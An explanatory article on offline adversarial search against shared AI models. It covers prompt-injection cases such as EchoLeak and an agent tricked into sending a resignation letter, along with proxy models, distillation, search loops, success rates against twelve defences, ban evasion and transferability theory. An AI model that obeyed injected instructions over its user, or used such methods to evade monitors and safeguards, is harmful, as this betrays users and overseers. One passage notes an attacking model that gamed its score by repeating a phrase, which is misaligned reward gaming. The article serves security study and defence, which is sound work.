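# Offline adversarial search against shared AI models: does it favour attackers or defenders?

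## What is offline search against a shared model?

Offline adversarial search is a way of attacking an AI system by experimenting on a private copy of the model inside it. The attacker tries inputs on the copy, keeps those that come closest to causing the wrong behaviour, alters them and tries again. The attacker sends only the finished input to the real target. The method matters most where many organisations run the same model, or closely related ones, because an input that works on the copy may work on all of them. Whether sharing a model also helps defenders is disputed, and security researchers were having much the same argument about ordinary software in 2003.

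Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model to handle their incoming email. The model sorts messages, drafts replies and looks things up in company files. An attacker has a copy of it and wants a message that will make the model send confidential documents to an outside address. The first several thousand versions fail on the copy, but a computer can generate and test that many over a weekend. The companies see only the email that arrives on Monday morning, which already works on the copy.

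Something close to this has happened. Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that a single email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot retrieve a company's internal data for the sender, without the recipient clicking on anything. As in the example, a great many customers share this assistant, which is built into Word, Outlook and Teams. The security startup Aim Security spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot before it found the flaw, which it named EchoLeak. This was not offline search in the strict sense, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Aim told Microsoft about the flaw instead of using it, and Microsoft said its customers were unaffected.

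### Identical parameters, different surroundings

Mechanically, a language model is a very large formula, and its parameters are the numbers in it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines parameters as numerical components, learned from data during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Most of them are "weights", which set the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. After training, the parameters stay fixed until somebody updates the model.

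To produce a reply, a computer converts the text so far into numbers, combines them with the model's parameters layer by layer, and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Two computers with the same parameters and the same text will compute the same probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. This makes a private copy very useful to an attacker, since a test on the copy is very nearly a test on the target.

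Most products draw the next token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Software can instead take the most probable token every time, which removes the randomness. In their study of shared flaws, *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) fix the rule for picking tokens so that they can treat each model as a deterministic function.

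In symbols, the model's output at company *i* is

*output* = *f*(θ, *sᵢ*, *x*, *r*)

where θ stands for the parameters, *sᵢ* for everything that company *i* has set up around the model, *x* for the incoming email and *r* for the random draws. The attacker writes *x* and holds θ. The attacker does not control *r* and usually has to guess at *sᵢ*.

Random draws protect the companies less than one might hope. Suppose a message succeeds in 60% of draws and the attacker has guessed the surroundings correctly. Sent once to each of the 1,000 companies, it misdirects the model at about 600 of them. Sent three times, it succeeds at least once at about 936, since the chance of three failures in a row is 0.4³, or 6.4%. (This assumes that the draws are independent and that nobody reacts to the early failures.)

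Differences in how companies set up the model are a more serious obstacle. Each company gives the model its own standing instructions, and a message that works after one set of instructions may fail after another. Companies also connect the model to different tools, so a message telling it to forward a file by email fails if the model can't send email. Some companies also add filters, such as safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous. A deployment is a single product's or organisation's use of a model, with its own instructions, tools and filters, so the example has one model and 1,000 deployments. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2010) made a similar point about ordinary computers in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, noting that two computers may run the same operating system but have different firewalls, antivirus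 programs, patches and configurations.

So companies that use the same model can still be different targets, and how much the difference matters depends on the attack. A message that works only with one particular set of instructions will succeed against a few companies, while one that exploits something in θ that shows up under almost any instructions could succeed against nearly all of them.

### Kinds of attack and kinds of access

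An adversarial input is crafted to make a model behave in a way its operator does not want. Researchers first studied such inputs mainly in spam filters and image classifiers. A change to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel it. With language models, the input is usually text and the range of bad outcomes is wider. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define a set of safe outputs for each task and count an attack as successful when the model's output falls outside that set.

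Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two types of adversarial input that are easy to confuse. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to do something its developer forbids, such as explain how to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, the user is normally the victim. Someone else plants instructions in material the model processes for the user, such as an email, a shared document or a web page. The 1,000-company case is a prompt injection.

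OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the AI agent in the company's web browser. A second model, which OpenAI had trained to look for such attacks, planted an email in a test user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its text as an instruction and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, told Goldman that this kind of failure comes from a basic design flaw: agents handle trusted and untrusted text in the same "thought process". The model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one stretch of text, and nothing in the formula guarantees that it will obey only the request.

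Attackers also differ in what they know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls an attack white-box only if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to send it inputs and observe its outputs. NIST calls everything in between gray-box, which, read literally, includes attacks by someone who has a model's parameters but not its training data. In looser common usage, white-box access means access to a model's internals, above all its parameters, and black-box access means access only to its outputs. An attacker with access to the internals can calculate which changes to an input would push the output in the desired direction, while one with black-box access has to infer this by trial and error.

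The kind of access an attacker gets depends largely on how the developer released the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, and run it on their own machines. A hosted model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude 4, runs only on servers its provider controls, and customers reach it over the internet. Bengio and colleagues list several intermediate arrangements, such as hosts that let customers adjust a model for their own needs without giving them the parameters.

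Offline search means testing attacks on a copy of the model that the attacker controls, while online search means testing them on the live target, where each attempt leaves a trace. If the attacker in the example had tested 10,000 drafts by emailing them to the companies, the companies would have had 10,000 chances to notice, save the evidence and block the sender. Offline, the same 10,000 drafts take some computing time, and the defenders see none of them. An attacker who cannot get the target model may search a surrogate, a different model that stands in for it, and hope that the result carries over. This is called transfer when it succeeds, and it happens often enough that NIST lists it among the standard methods of black-box attack. Bengio and colleagues warn that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed models, where the flaws would be harder to find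 directly because providers can monitor and control use.

The population under attack can be called a monoculture. In *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, the computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (2008) reported on a workshop that examined a US Air Force plan to put virtually identical software on all its new desktop computers. They define a monoculture as an environment in which most systems run "apparently identical software components for some or all services". This definition allows a few systems to differ and requires the rest to share only some components. The 1,000 companies therefore form a monoculture even if no two of them have the same instructions, tools or filters.

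The boundaries of a monoculture are harder to identify among AI models, because models with different names and parameters can still have much in common. Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suspect that this passes on flaws as well as skills. They use the term "vulnerability monoculture" for a population of models that looks diverse but fails under the same few attacks.

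### Two opposed claims

The case against sharing a model is that an exploit found in private works against everyone who uses it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large general-purpose models, compares their role in security to an operating system's. A model that sits under many applications may become a "single point of failure" for all of them, and so a prime target. The survey cites an experiment in which one string of text, added to any input, could make the language model GPT-2 produce a predefined passage. Bengio and colleagues see the same risk across whole economies, since a few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education.

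Much of this argument is about cost. Suppose that a search costs the attacker $100,000 and that misdirecting the model at one company brings in $1,000. If 1,000 companies used unrelated models, each needing its own search, no attack would be profitable. If they all shared one model, a single search could bring in $1 million. Birman and Schneider similarly write that one attacker can do considerable damage in a monoculture for a smaller investment than a diverse population would require.

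The argument for sharing a model is that the best security experts can protect it and need to fix it only once. The same survey also argues that applications can inherit strengths as well as weaknesses from the underlying model, which would make the model a security "choke point", and that whoever maintains a widely used model can typically spend far more on protecting it than the maker of any one application. Schneier, who co-wrote a 2003 warning about software monocultures, granted in 2010 that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two configured by less expert staff.

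Defenders can also share costs. A security programme that costs $10 million a year is too expensive for almost any of the 1,000 companies alone, but comes to $10,000 each if they share it. OpenAI claims that a developer defending its own model also has white-box access, knowledge of its own defences, and a great deal of computing power for finding attacks before outsiders do. After its automated search found a new class of prompt injections, the company trained a more resistant version of the model and supplied it to every user of the browser. OpenAI has an obvious interest in promoting this account, though it concedes in the same post that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

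Both sides think that sharing a model turns one piece of work into 1,000 results. They disagree about whether attackers or defenders will finish their work first, and about how completely a fix undoes the attacker's work.

### Likelihood, damage and duration

Part of the disagreement comes from conflating three questions: how likely someone is to find an input that breaks the model, how much damage that input does (counting both the number of companies affected and the loss at each), and how long it keeps working. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, which leaves duration as part of severity. For shared models, it is useful to consider duration separately because it depends strongly on how people run the model.

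Having an expert team harden a shared model makes a break less likely but doesn't reduce the damage if one happens. Suppose 1,000 companies each run a separate model with a 5% chance of being broken in a given year. Suppose also that a single, well-guarded shared model would have a 1% chance, and that an exploit against it would work at every company. With separate models, about 50 companies are victims in an average year, and the number doesn't vary much. With the shared model the average is only 10, but that comes from all 1,000 companies being hit in one year out of a hundred and none in the other 99. A company that cares only about its own risk should prefer the shared model, while a regulator responsible for 1,000 hospitals might well prefer separate ones. The percentages and the assumption that an exploit works everywhere are invented, and the real chances of a break and the reach of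 a typical exploit would have to be measured.

An attacker who searched offline can hold a working exploit for months before using it, and during that time the defenders have no reason to look for it. Repairs can also take months. Aim found the Copilot flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which attempted a fix in April and discovered further problems in May. The process took five months, which Gruss called very high for something of this sort. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

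The fix, at least, was easy to distribute. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and patched it on its own servers. Customers had to do nothing. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall downloaded copies or make their owners update them. If the 1,000 companies each ran a downloaded copy, each would have to install the repaired version, and the attacker's email would keep working against any company that hadn't.

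## How does an attacker get a copy and search it?

Virus writers tested their work in private long before anyone attacked language models. A virus that common antivirus programs detect is nearly worthless, so its author wants to know in advance which programs will catch it. Asking the antivirus companies would give them a sample. Counter-antivirus services avoid that risk by selling private scans. A customer submits a file, and the service runs it through many antivirus engines and reports which ones flag it. According to TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*, criminals used one such site, AVCheck, to do this "without raising alarms".

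In May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish police took AVCheck and three related sites offline. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reports that criminals had used the sites for more than a decade, and that services of this type charged between $15 and $1,000, depending on how many tests the customer wanted. The FBI connected one of the four sites to at least 37 other investigations.

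The customers had hidden their tests from antivirus companies but not from the people running the service. Investigators made undercover purchases and traced email addresses to known ransomware groups, according to *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas. SecurityWeek reported that police also seized the service's database and put up a fake login page to warn its users. Someone who runs an AI model on their own computer avoids this problem because no service operator can see their tests. MITRE ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that owning the hardware gives an attacker complete control of the environment and that such machines can be hard to trace.

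### Where the copy comes from

Anyone can buy an antivirus program, so virus writers have always had one to test against. Whether an attacker can get a copy of an AI model depends on the target. ATLAS calls a stand-in for the target a "proxy" and describes its purpose as simulating complete access to the target "in a fully offline manner".

The closest copy is often the easiest to get. If the 1,000 companies in the email example run an open-weight model, the attacker can download the same file, so θ on the attacker's machine matches θ at every company. The attacker still doesn't know each company's own setup, *sᵢ*, but it sometimes leaks. In April 2026 MITRE added an entry to ATLAS on agent configuration files that anyone can find online. These files can contain an agent's standing instructions and its list of tools, which is most of what the attacker would otherwise have to guess.

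The attacker still needs to know which model the companies use and whether they have changed it. A company may have trained the downloaded model further on its own data, so that the public version is similar to the target but not identical. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) included such a pair in its tests, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign, a version that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. A fixed, publicly known attack text succeeded in 35% of cases on the original and 5% on MetaSecAlign. An automated search that could adapt to each model succeeded in 100% and 96%. A particular text can therefore work far better on one version of a model than on another, even when an adaptive search breaks both almost equally often. MetaSecAlign's extra training targeted this type of attack, and training a model to answer questions about insurance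 would probably make less difference.

Sometimes the attacker needs an exact copy of only one part of the deployment. Many companies screen incoming text with a safety classifier published by someone else. PromptGuard, for example, is a small language model trained to recognise known attacks, and the attacker can download it as easily as the companies can. It gives a confidence score as well as a verdict, so the attacker can tell whether a new draft came closer to passing. It gives no information about the model behind the filter, though, and the email still has to misdirect that model once it gets through. Keeping the filter on a server offers limited protection, since Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, approximated hosted filters by training a surrogate on their answers.

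Such distillation had already worked against an email filter in 2019. The security company Proofpoint sold a system that rated how safe each email looked and wrote the ratings into the email's headers, the technical lines at the top. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published the code they had used to collect these ratings and build a "copy-cat" model. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces MITRE's record of the case, describes the steps. The researchers picked one rating, which ran from about 1 to 999 with higher numbers for safer emails, and trained a neural network to predict it from the words in an email. They then studied the copy offline to see which words mattered ("software" and "unsub" counted against an email). This let them write malicious emails that the real filter rated as safe.

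*CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), records the flaw. The case was unusually favourable to the attackers because Proofpoint gave them a score out of 999 for every email, and a model that looked only at which words appeared was enough to find the pattern. ATLAS recommends that providers reveal less, for instance by reducing the precision of the numbers they return.

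Distilling a large language model takes far more queries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six companies and described a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that disguise where requests come from. According to these accounts, the companies wanted to improve their own products. An attacker who only wants a surrogate for one narrow behaviour could need far fewer queries. In both cases the copying happens online, where the provider can see it.

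Providers have become better at stopping distillation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began in early July 2026 and tried to extract the models' private reasoning, which a model produces before it answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The three agencies also advise AI companies to subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation. An attacker who trained a surrogate on altered answers would get a copy with errors that are hard to find.

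Even an undisturbed distilled copy may be least accurate where an attacker most needs accuracy, in reproducing the original's refusals. Anthropic warns that distillation copies a model's capabilities without equally robust safeguards. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) found this on a small scale, using a copy trained only on the answers of Meditron, a medical model. The copy was significantly more willing than Meditron to comply with harmful requests, and an automated search for jailbreaks succeeded on it in all 100 test cases. This makes the copy less useful for attacking the original, because a search on a copy that complies too easily will stop at inputs that the original would refuse. A distilled copy can still be a better surrogate than a model unrelated to the target.

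Stolen weights avoid all of this. They are as exact as a download and include whatever safety training the provider did. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, which reproduces a MITRE record, describes an exercise in which a red team had the target model and its data. The team worked out adversarial inputs offline, checked them briefly against the live service, and then replayed them there successfully. A stolen copy goes out of date when the provider retrains or replaces the hosted model.

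There is little evidence that criminals build proxies of AI models. MITRE's ATLAS grades each technique by how far it has got in practice. Training a proxy on the target's answers is graded "demonstrated", and using an off-the-shelf model as a proxy is graded only "feasible". Neither has the higher grade, "realized", which is for techniques seen in real incidents. However, a technique designed to be invisible to defenders would be slow to earn that grade even if criminals were using it.

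### The search loop

The search has the same basic structure however the attacker got the copy. Nasr and colleagues break it into four repeating steps. The attacker, or more often a program, proposes candidate inputs, scores each one by running it on the model, selects the most promising, and uses those to update whatever produces the next batch.

Scoring the drafts is harder than it sounds. In the email example, the first several thousand drafts all fail to make the model send out confidential documents. If the attacker learns only that they failed, each new draft is another blind guess, so the attacker needs a way to recognise near misses. An attacker who has the parameters can look at the probability the model assigns to the desired output. A draft that raises this probability from one in a million to one in a thousand is worth keeping, even though it still fails.

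Nasr and colleagues describe four forms of the loop, which differ mainly in who or what makes the proposals. Gradient methods use calculus to measure how much the output would change if each number in the input changed slightly, which shows the direction to push each number. This works very well on images, because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter. But there is no word halfway between "invoice" and "invitation", so with text the program has to calculate an ideal change and then jump to the nearest real token, where the calculation may no longer hold. The paper calls current gradient methods for text "still unreliable" and recommends the other three forms.

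How much a private copy helps an attacker depends on the form of search. Only someone with a model's parameters can compute its gradients. The other forms need only the model's answers, so for them the main advantage of a copy is that nobody is monitoring the search.

In reinforcement learning, a second language model writes the attacks and learns from the results. It sends a candidate, receives the target's response and a score, and tries again, five times per session. After 32 sessions, the training procedure adjusts the attacking model's parameters to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. Against one defence, the attacker failed at first, then found a handful of inputs that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited details of how the defence worked. Where the score rewarded making a particular phrase more likely, the attacking model also learned to repeat the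 phrase many times, which raised the score without showing much about the defence. People running such a search therefore have to check that its successes are real.

Evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidates and makes new ones from the best. At each step in the version Nasr and colleagues built, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) read some earlier attempts and their results and wrote eight new variants. Another model rated each variant's effect on the target from 1 to 10. The researchers also tried using the target's output probabilities as the score but did not find them useful, so this attack used only text that any customer could see.

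In the fourth form of search, people propose, judge and revise attacks by hand. The researchers ran a public contest with over 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, each a prompt injection against an AI agent. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use as it ran. Most attackers see less than that of somebody else's system, but they would see about as much on their own copy.

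### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions used these methods on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Nasr and colleagues say the rates were low because the designers had tested their defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or with automated searches that were weak or ignored the defence. The new attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker adjusted them to each defence.

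| How the defence works | Highest success rates that Nasr and colleagues give in their main account |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions tell the model to keep to its task or refuse harm | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, above 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Developers train the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, 100%; StruQ, every case tested; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| A separate classifier screens the text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, above 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
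| A hidden test checks whether the input has hijacked the model | MELON, 95%; Data Sentinel, above 80% |

The result for MELON shows how much knowing a defence helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's, and flags an attack if the agent takes the same actions again. The evolutionary search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about MELON, and in 95% once the researchers gave it MELON's paper and code. A company that relies on a published defence should assume that attackers have read the paper.

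These rates depend heavily on the underlying model. The attack broke Spotlighting in 99% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro but in 47% with GPT-5 Mini, which was harder to attack under nearly every defence. The search stopped after 800 queries per case, and the researchers believe that more queries would have broken GPT-5 Mini too, though they didn't test this. Some agents fix their plan before reading any untrusted text, which limits the kinds of work they can do. The researchers left these out because the attack would be bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios.

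The researchers attacked the defended systems directly, some of them over the internet, so none of this was strictly offline search. But they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and set their budgets without allowing for blocked accounts. Their results therefore suggest what an attacker with an exact copy could achieve through a long, uninterrupted search. An attacker with a surrogate could search just as freely but would be less certain that the results apply to the target.

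Human contestants broke all 29 of the scenarios that both they and the automated evolutionary search attempted, while the search broke 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of up to several hundred people succeeded, while the search got a single run. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best scored 75% and the other two scored below the search. The study dates from October 2025, and the search should have improved since then, because it gets its ideas from a language model and language models have improved.

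Between 0.2% and 1% of the contestants' submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini at its low reasoning setting, depending on the challenge and on whether a defence was in place. That is 100 to 500 attempts for each success, and the operator of a live system could have logged every one.

### What going offline saves

Those logs could get an attacker's accounts banned. Nasr and colleagues note that one standard gradient search takes 500 steps, with 512 trials at each step, to optimise an attack text of only 20 tokens. That makes 256,000 trials. As a rough illustration, suppose an attacker ran a search of this size on a hosted model, using a different method because a hosted model doesn't reveal its gradients. If the provider flagged one trial in 1,000 as suspicious and banned an account after ten flags, the search would draw 256 flags and use up about 26 accounts.

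On a private copy, the same 256,000 trials use up no accounts. The attacker then has to find out which results work on the real target. Suppose the search produced 20 good candidates and each has an independent 10% chance of transferring. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Sending all 20 to the target would draw 0.02 flags on average, so the provider would almost certainly get no warnings, compared with 256 if the whole search had run on the target.

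The flag rate and the ban rule are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the provider flagged one trial in 100, which seems possible for inputs designed to cause harm, the online search would use up 256 accounts. The calculation also assumes that the provider treats each account separately, which providers increasingly do not do. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, says that OpenAI responds to coordinated copying of its models by closing whole networks of linked accounts, thousands and sometimes tens of thousands in a week. Under that policy, an attacker who spread a search over 26 accounts could lose all of them at the first mistake.

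However, accounts are not very hard to get. The distillers that Anthropic caught had about 24,000 accounts and averaged about 670 exchanges per account. At that rate, 256,000 trials would take about 380 accounts, which is a nuisance for a lone criminal but a minor expense for an organisation on the distillers' scale. Going offline helps most when attackers have few resources or badly need to avoid attention.

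A more serious objection is that the best searches now need far fewer than 256,000 trials. When the evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues broke Gemini 2.5 Pro without added defences, it needed a median of 13 queries. Even for the hardest combination of model and defence, the median was 110. If monitoring flags one trial in 1,000, an attacker could run that search online and probably never be flagged. These medians exclude failed searches, but they suggest that an attacker with a single target and a known setup has little reason to get a copy.

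An attacker targeting 1,000 companies at once wants a message that works across many sets of instructions and tools. Trying each of 110 drafts on 100 imitation deployments, with five random draws each, takes 55,000 runs. With a private copy, the attacker needs only enough computing time. An attacker without one could sign up as an ordinary customer of the same hosted model and build the imitations there, but the provider could see all 55,000 runs. A private copy is therefore more useful when an attack has to cover more deployments.

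*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that hosted models had been difficult to jailbreak because attackers couldn't use the internal parameters to tailor their attacks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated search using only a hosted system's responses could defeat two leading companies' safeguards. It took about $330 and 660,000 queries in one case and $210 and 800,000 queries in the other. However, the search ran on accounts exempt from bans, and it left a trail of flagged queries that would probably have got an ordinary account closed. If queries are that cheap, the main deterrent to searching online is this trail, which an attacker with a private copy doesn't leave.

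The offline half of the calculation also has a weak point, because it assumes that the 20 candidates succeed or fail independently. They all come from one search on one copy, and a search that finds a productive trick tends to produce variations on it. If the 20 candidates are four tricks with five versions of each, and all the versions of a trick work or fail together, the chance that at least one works drops from 88% to 34%. If they all rely on a single quirk of the copy, the chance is only 10%, the same as for a single candidate.

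## Why does an attack found on one model work on another?

The 10% chance of transfer in that calculation was invented, and it isn't obvious why the real chance should be above zero. An attack found on an exact copy of a model should work on the original because their parameters are the same, but a surrogate has different parameters. Two neural networks that start training from different random parameters finish with different ones, so one might expect an attack tuned to the first to fail on the second.

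Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that an attack computed for one network can also fool another, contrary to what they called the natural expectation. They trained several networks to read handwritten digits. For each network, they computed very small changes to the pictures that made it misread them, then showed the altered pictures to the other networks. Pictures altered to fool a small network fooled a larger one 6.6% of the time, and pictures altered to fool the larger one fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. These rates are low, but random noise at least one and a half times as strong as the alterations fooled neither network. Attacks also carried over between networks trained on separate halves of the data.

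Attacks could transfer between two models much more often in one direction than the other. Pictures altered to fool one simple linear classifier also fooled a closely related one 87% of the time, while pictures altered to fool the second fooled the first only 12% of the time. Fooling the first classifier had taken larger alterations, which probably explains part of the difference.

Other researchers soon found the effect was widespread. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, which lets many tiny changes to an input add up to a large change in the output. They argued that this also explained transfer. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, studied transfer between quite different machine-learning techniques and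 attacked commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, then measured how much two models' weaknesses overlap. For two networks trained on handwritten digits, the attacks that worked on both filled a space of 25 dimensions, so the attacker had 25 independent directions in which to alter a picture. They also found that different models' decision boundaries, which separate inputs that get one answer from those that get another, lie very close together. An input pushed well past one model's boundary has therefore usually crossed the other's as well.

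### Following another model's gradient

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) worked out how much of an attack should carry over. A model's loss is a number that measures how wrong its answer is, so the attacker wants to raise it. The gradient of the target's loss, *g*, lists how fast the loss rises as each number in the input increases. A small change δ to the input therefore raises the loss by about δ · *g*, the sum of each change multiplied by its rate.

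Suppose the attacker may move the input a total distance ε. The best direct attack goes the whole distance along *g* and raises the loss by ε‖*g*‖, where ‖*g*‖ is the length of the gradient. An attacker who has only a surrogate goes the same distance along the surrogate's gradient, *ĝ*. The target's loss then rises by

ε (*ĝ* · *g*) / ‖*ĝ*‖ = ε‖*g*‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. In other words, the harm to the target equals the harm of a direct attack multiplied by the cosine of that angle. If the gradients point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the attacker loses nothing by using a surrogate. At 60 degrees the attack keeps half its force and at 90 degrees it keeps none. Beyond 90 degrees it makes the target more likely to answer correctly.

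A modest cosine is often enough. If a direct attack would raise the target's loss by 10, and the target makes a mistake once its loss has risen by 3, then a surrogate with a cosine of 0.3 will work. Random noise does far worse. In a 784-pixel picture, the size of the digits in these experiments, a random direction typically has a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.03, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. This fits the failure of noise in the 2013 experiment.

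The formula also contains ‖*g*‖, the size of the target's gradient, so a model whose loss changes steeply with its input is easier to attack from any surrogate. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the stability of the surrogate. A complicated model's loss has many small bumps that depend on the particular examples in its training data, and a search may climb one that the target doesn't have. They tested this on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. In the digit tests, the target and the surrogate each learned from 5,900 pictures, with none in common. Attacks transferred better from surrogates whose gradients lined up with the target's, and simpler surrogates typically did better than complicated ones.

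The derivation is only a rough guide for language models, because it holds for small steps or nearly linear functions, and an attacker can't take a small step from one word to another. It also doesn't explain the main question, which is why two separately trained networks should have gradients that point in similar directions.

### Fragile features in the training data

The best-known answer is that the models learned the same features from the same data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number, such as how furry the animal in a picture looks. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average, meaning it tends to predict the right label. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker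 makes the worst small change allowed to every input. A feature that is useful but not robust helps to classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can flip it with a change too small to see.

Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so a network will use a faint texture that people can't see as readily as it uses an animal's ears and tail. The texture is in the data, so other networks trained on similar data will tend to learn it too. An alteration that makes the texture match a different class will then mislead all the networks that use it.

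Ilyas and colleagues tested this with small photographs in ten classes. They altered each one imperceptibly so that an existing network put it in a wrong class, then changed its label to match the mistake. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally. This suggests that the alterations contained patterns useful for classifying ordinary photographs, and were not just glitches in the first network.

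The researchers also ran a harder version, in case a little visible information had leaked into the new labels. They gave every picture in a class the same wrong label, so whatever a person could see in the pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right.

To connect this to transfer, they then trained five types of network on the mislabelled pictures. The types that learned more from the pictures were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial inputs. Five types is a small sample, but the result is what the theory predicts.

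The theory doesn't cover every attack, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights. Such bugs should transfer badly, since nothing in the data causes them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are useful in the way ordinary ones are. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) attributes decision boundaries to "the data, algorithm, and luck", and finds that random choices in training strongly affect whether a specific attack transfers.

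### The same data in a second training run

Until recently, it was unclear how much luck matters for language models, because finding out requires training the same model from scratch several times. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used a public collection of models that other researchers had already trained this way, with three separate runs on each of 25 sets of training text. They made two versions of each of these 75 models by training it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Every model received the same examples, but in a different order for each version. They then collected 20 responses from each of the 150 resulting models to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared which prompts worked on which models.

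| What two models share | Correlation between the prompts that break them | A prompt that almost always breaks one also almost always breaks the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same original training run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same training text, separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither (separate runs on different sets of text) | 0.779 | 58.7% |

("Almost always" means in at least 90% of responses, and the correlations allow for sampling randomness.) A second training run on the same text produced a model that was hardly more like the first than a model trained on different text was. Using the same starting parameters and the same order of data barely raised the correlation, to 0.844. Tiny rounding differences between computations apparently add up over a training run to produce a different model, though they are harmless when a finished model answers a question.

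This counts against a simple version of the fragile-features theory, in which models share weaknesses because they share data. A weaker version is still plausible. The 25 training sets differ in their sources and in how their makers filtered and mixed them, so two sets can include some of the same text. They may then share many fragile patterns, which would help to explain why even models trained on different sets have a correlation as high as 0.779. The training text also accounted for about half of the variation in how often a model broke, though it had little effect on which prompts broke it.

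Part of the overlap between any two models arises because nearly all models refuse the plainest harmful requests and fail against the strongest jailbreaks. When Chang and colleagues removed the average effect of each jailbreak technique and each request from part of their data, the advantage of sharing a training run grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The pattern that remains is specific to the run, and it is so distinctive that responses to 50 random prompts were enough to identify a model's run among the 75 about 98% of the time.

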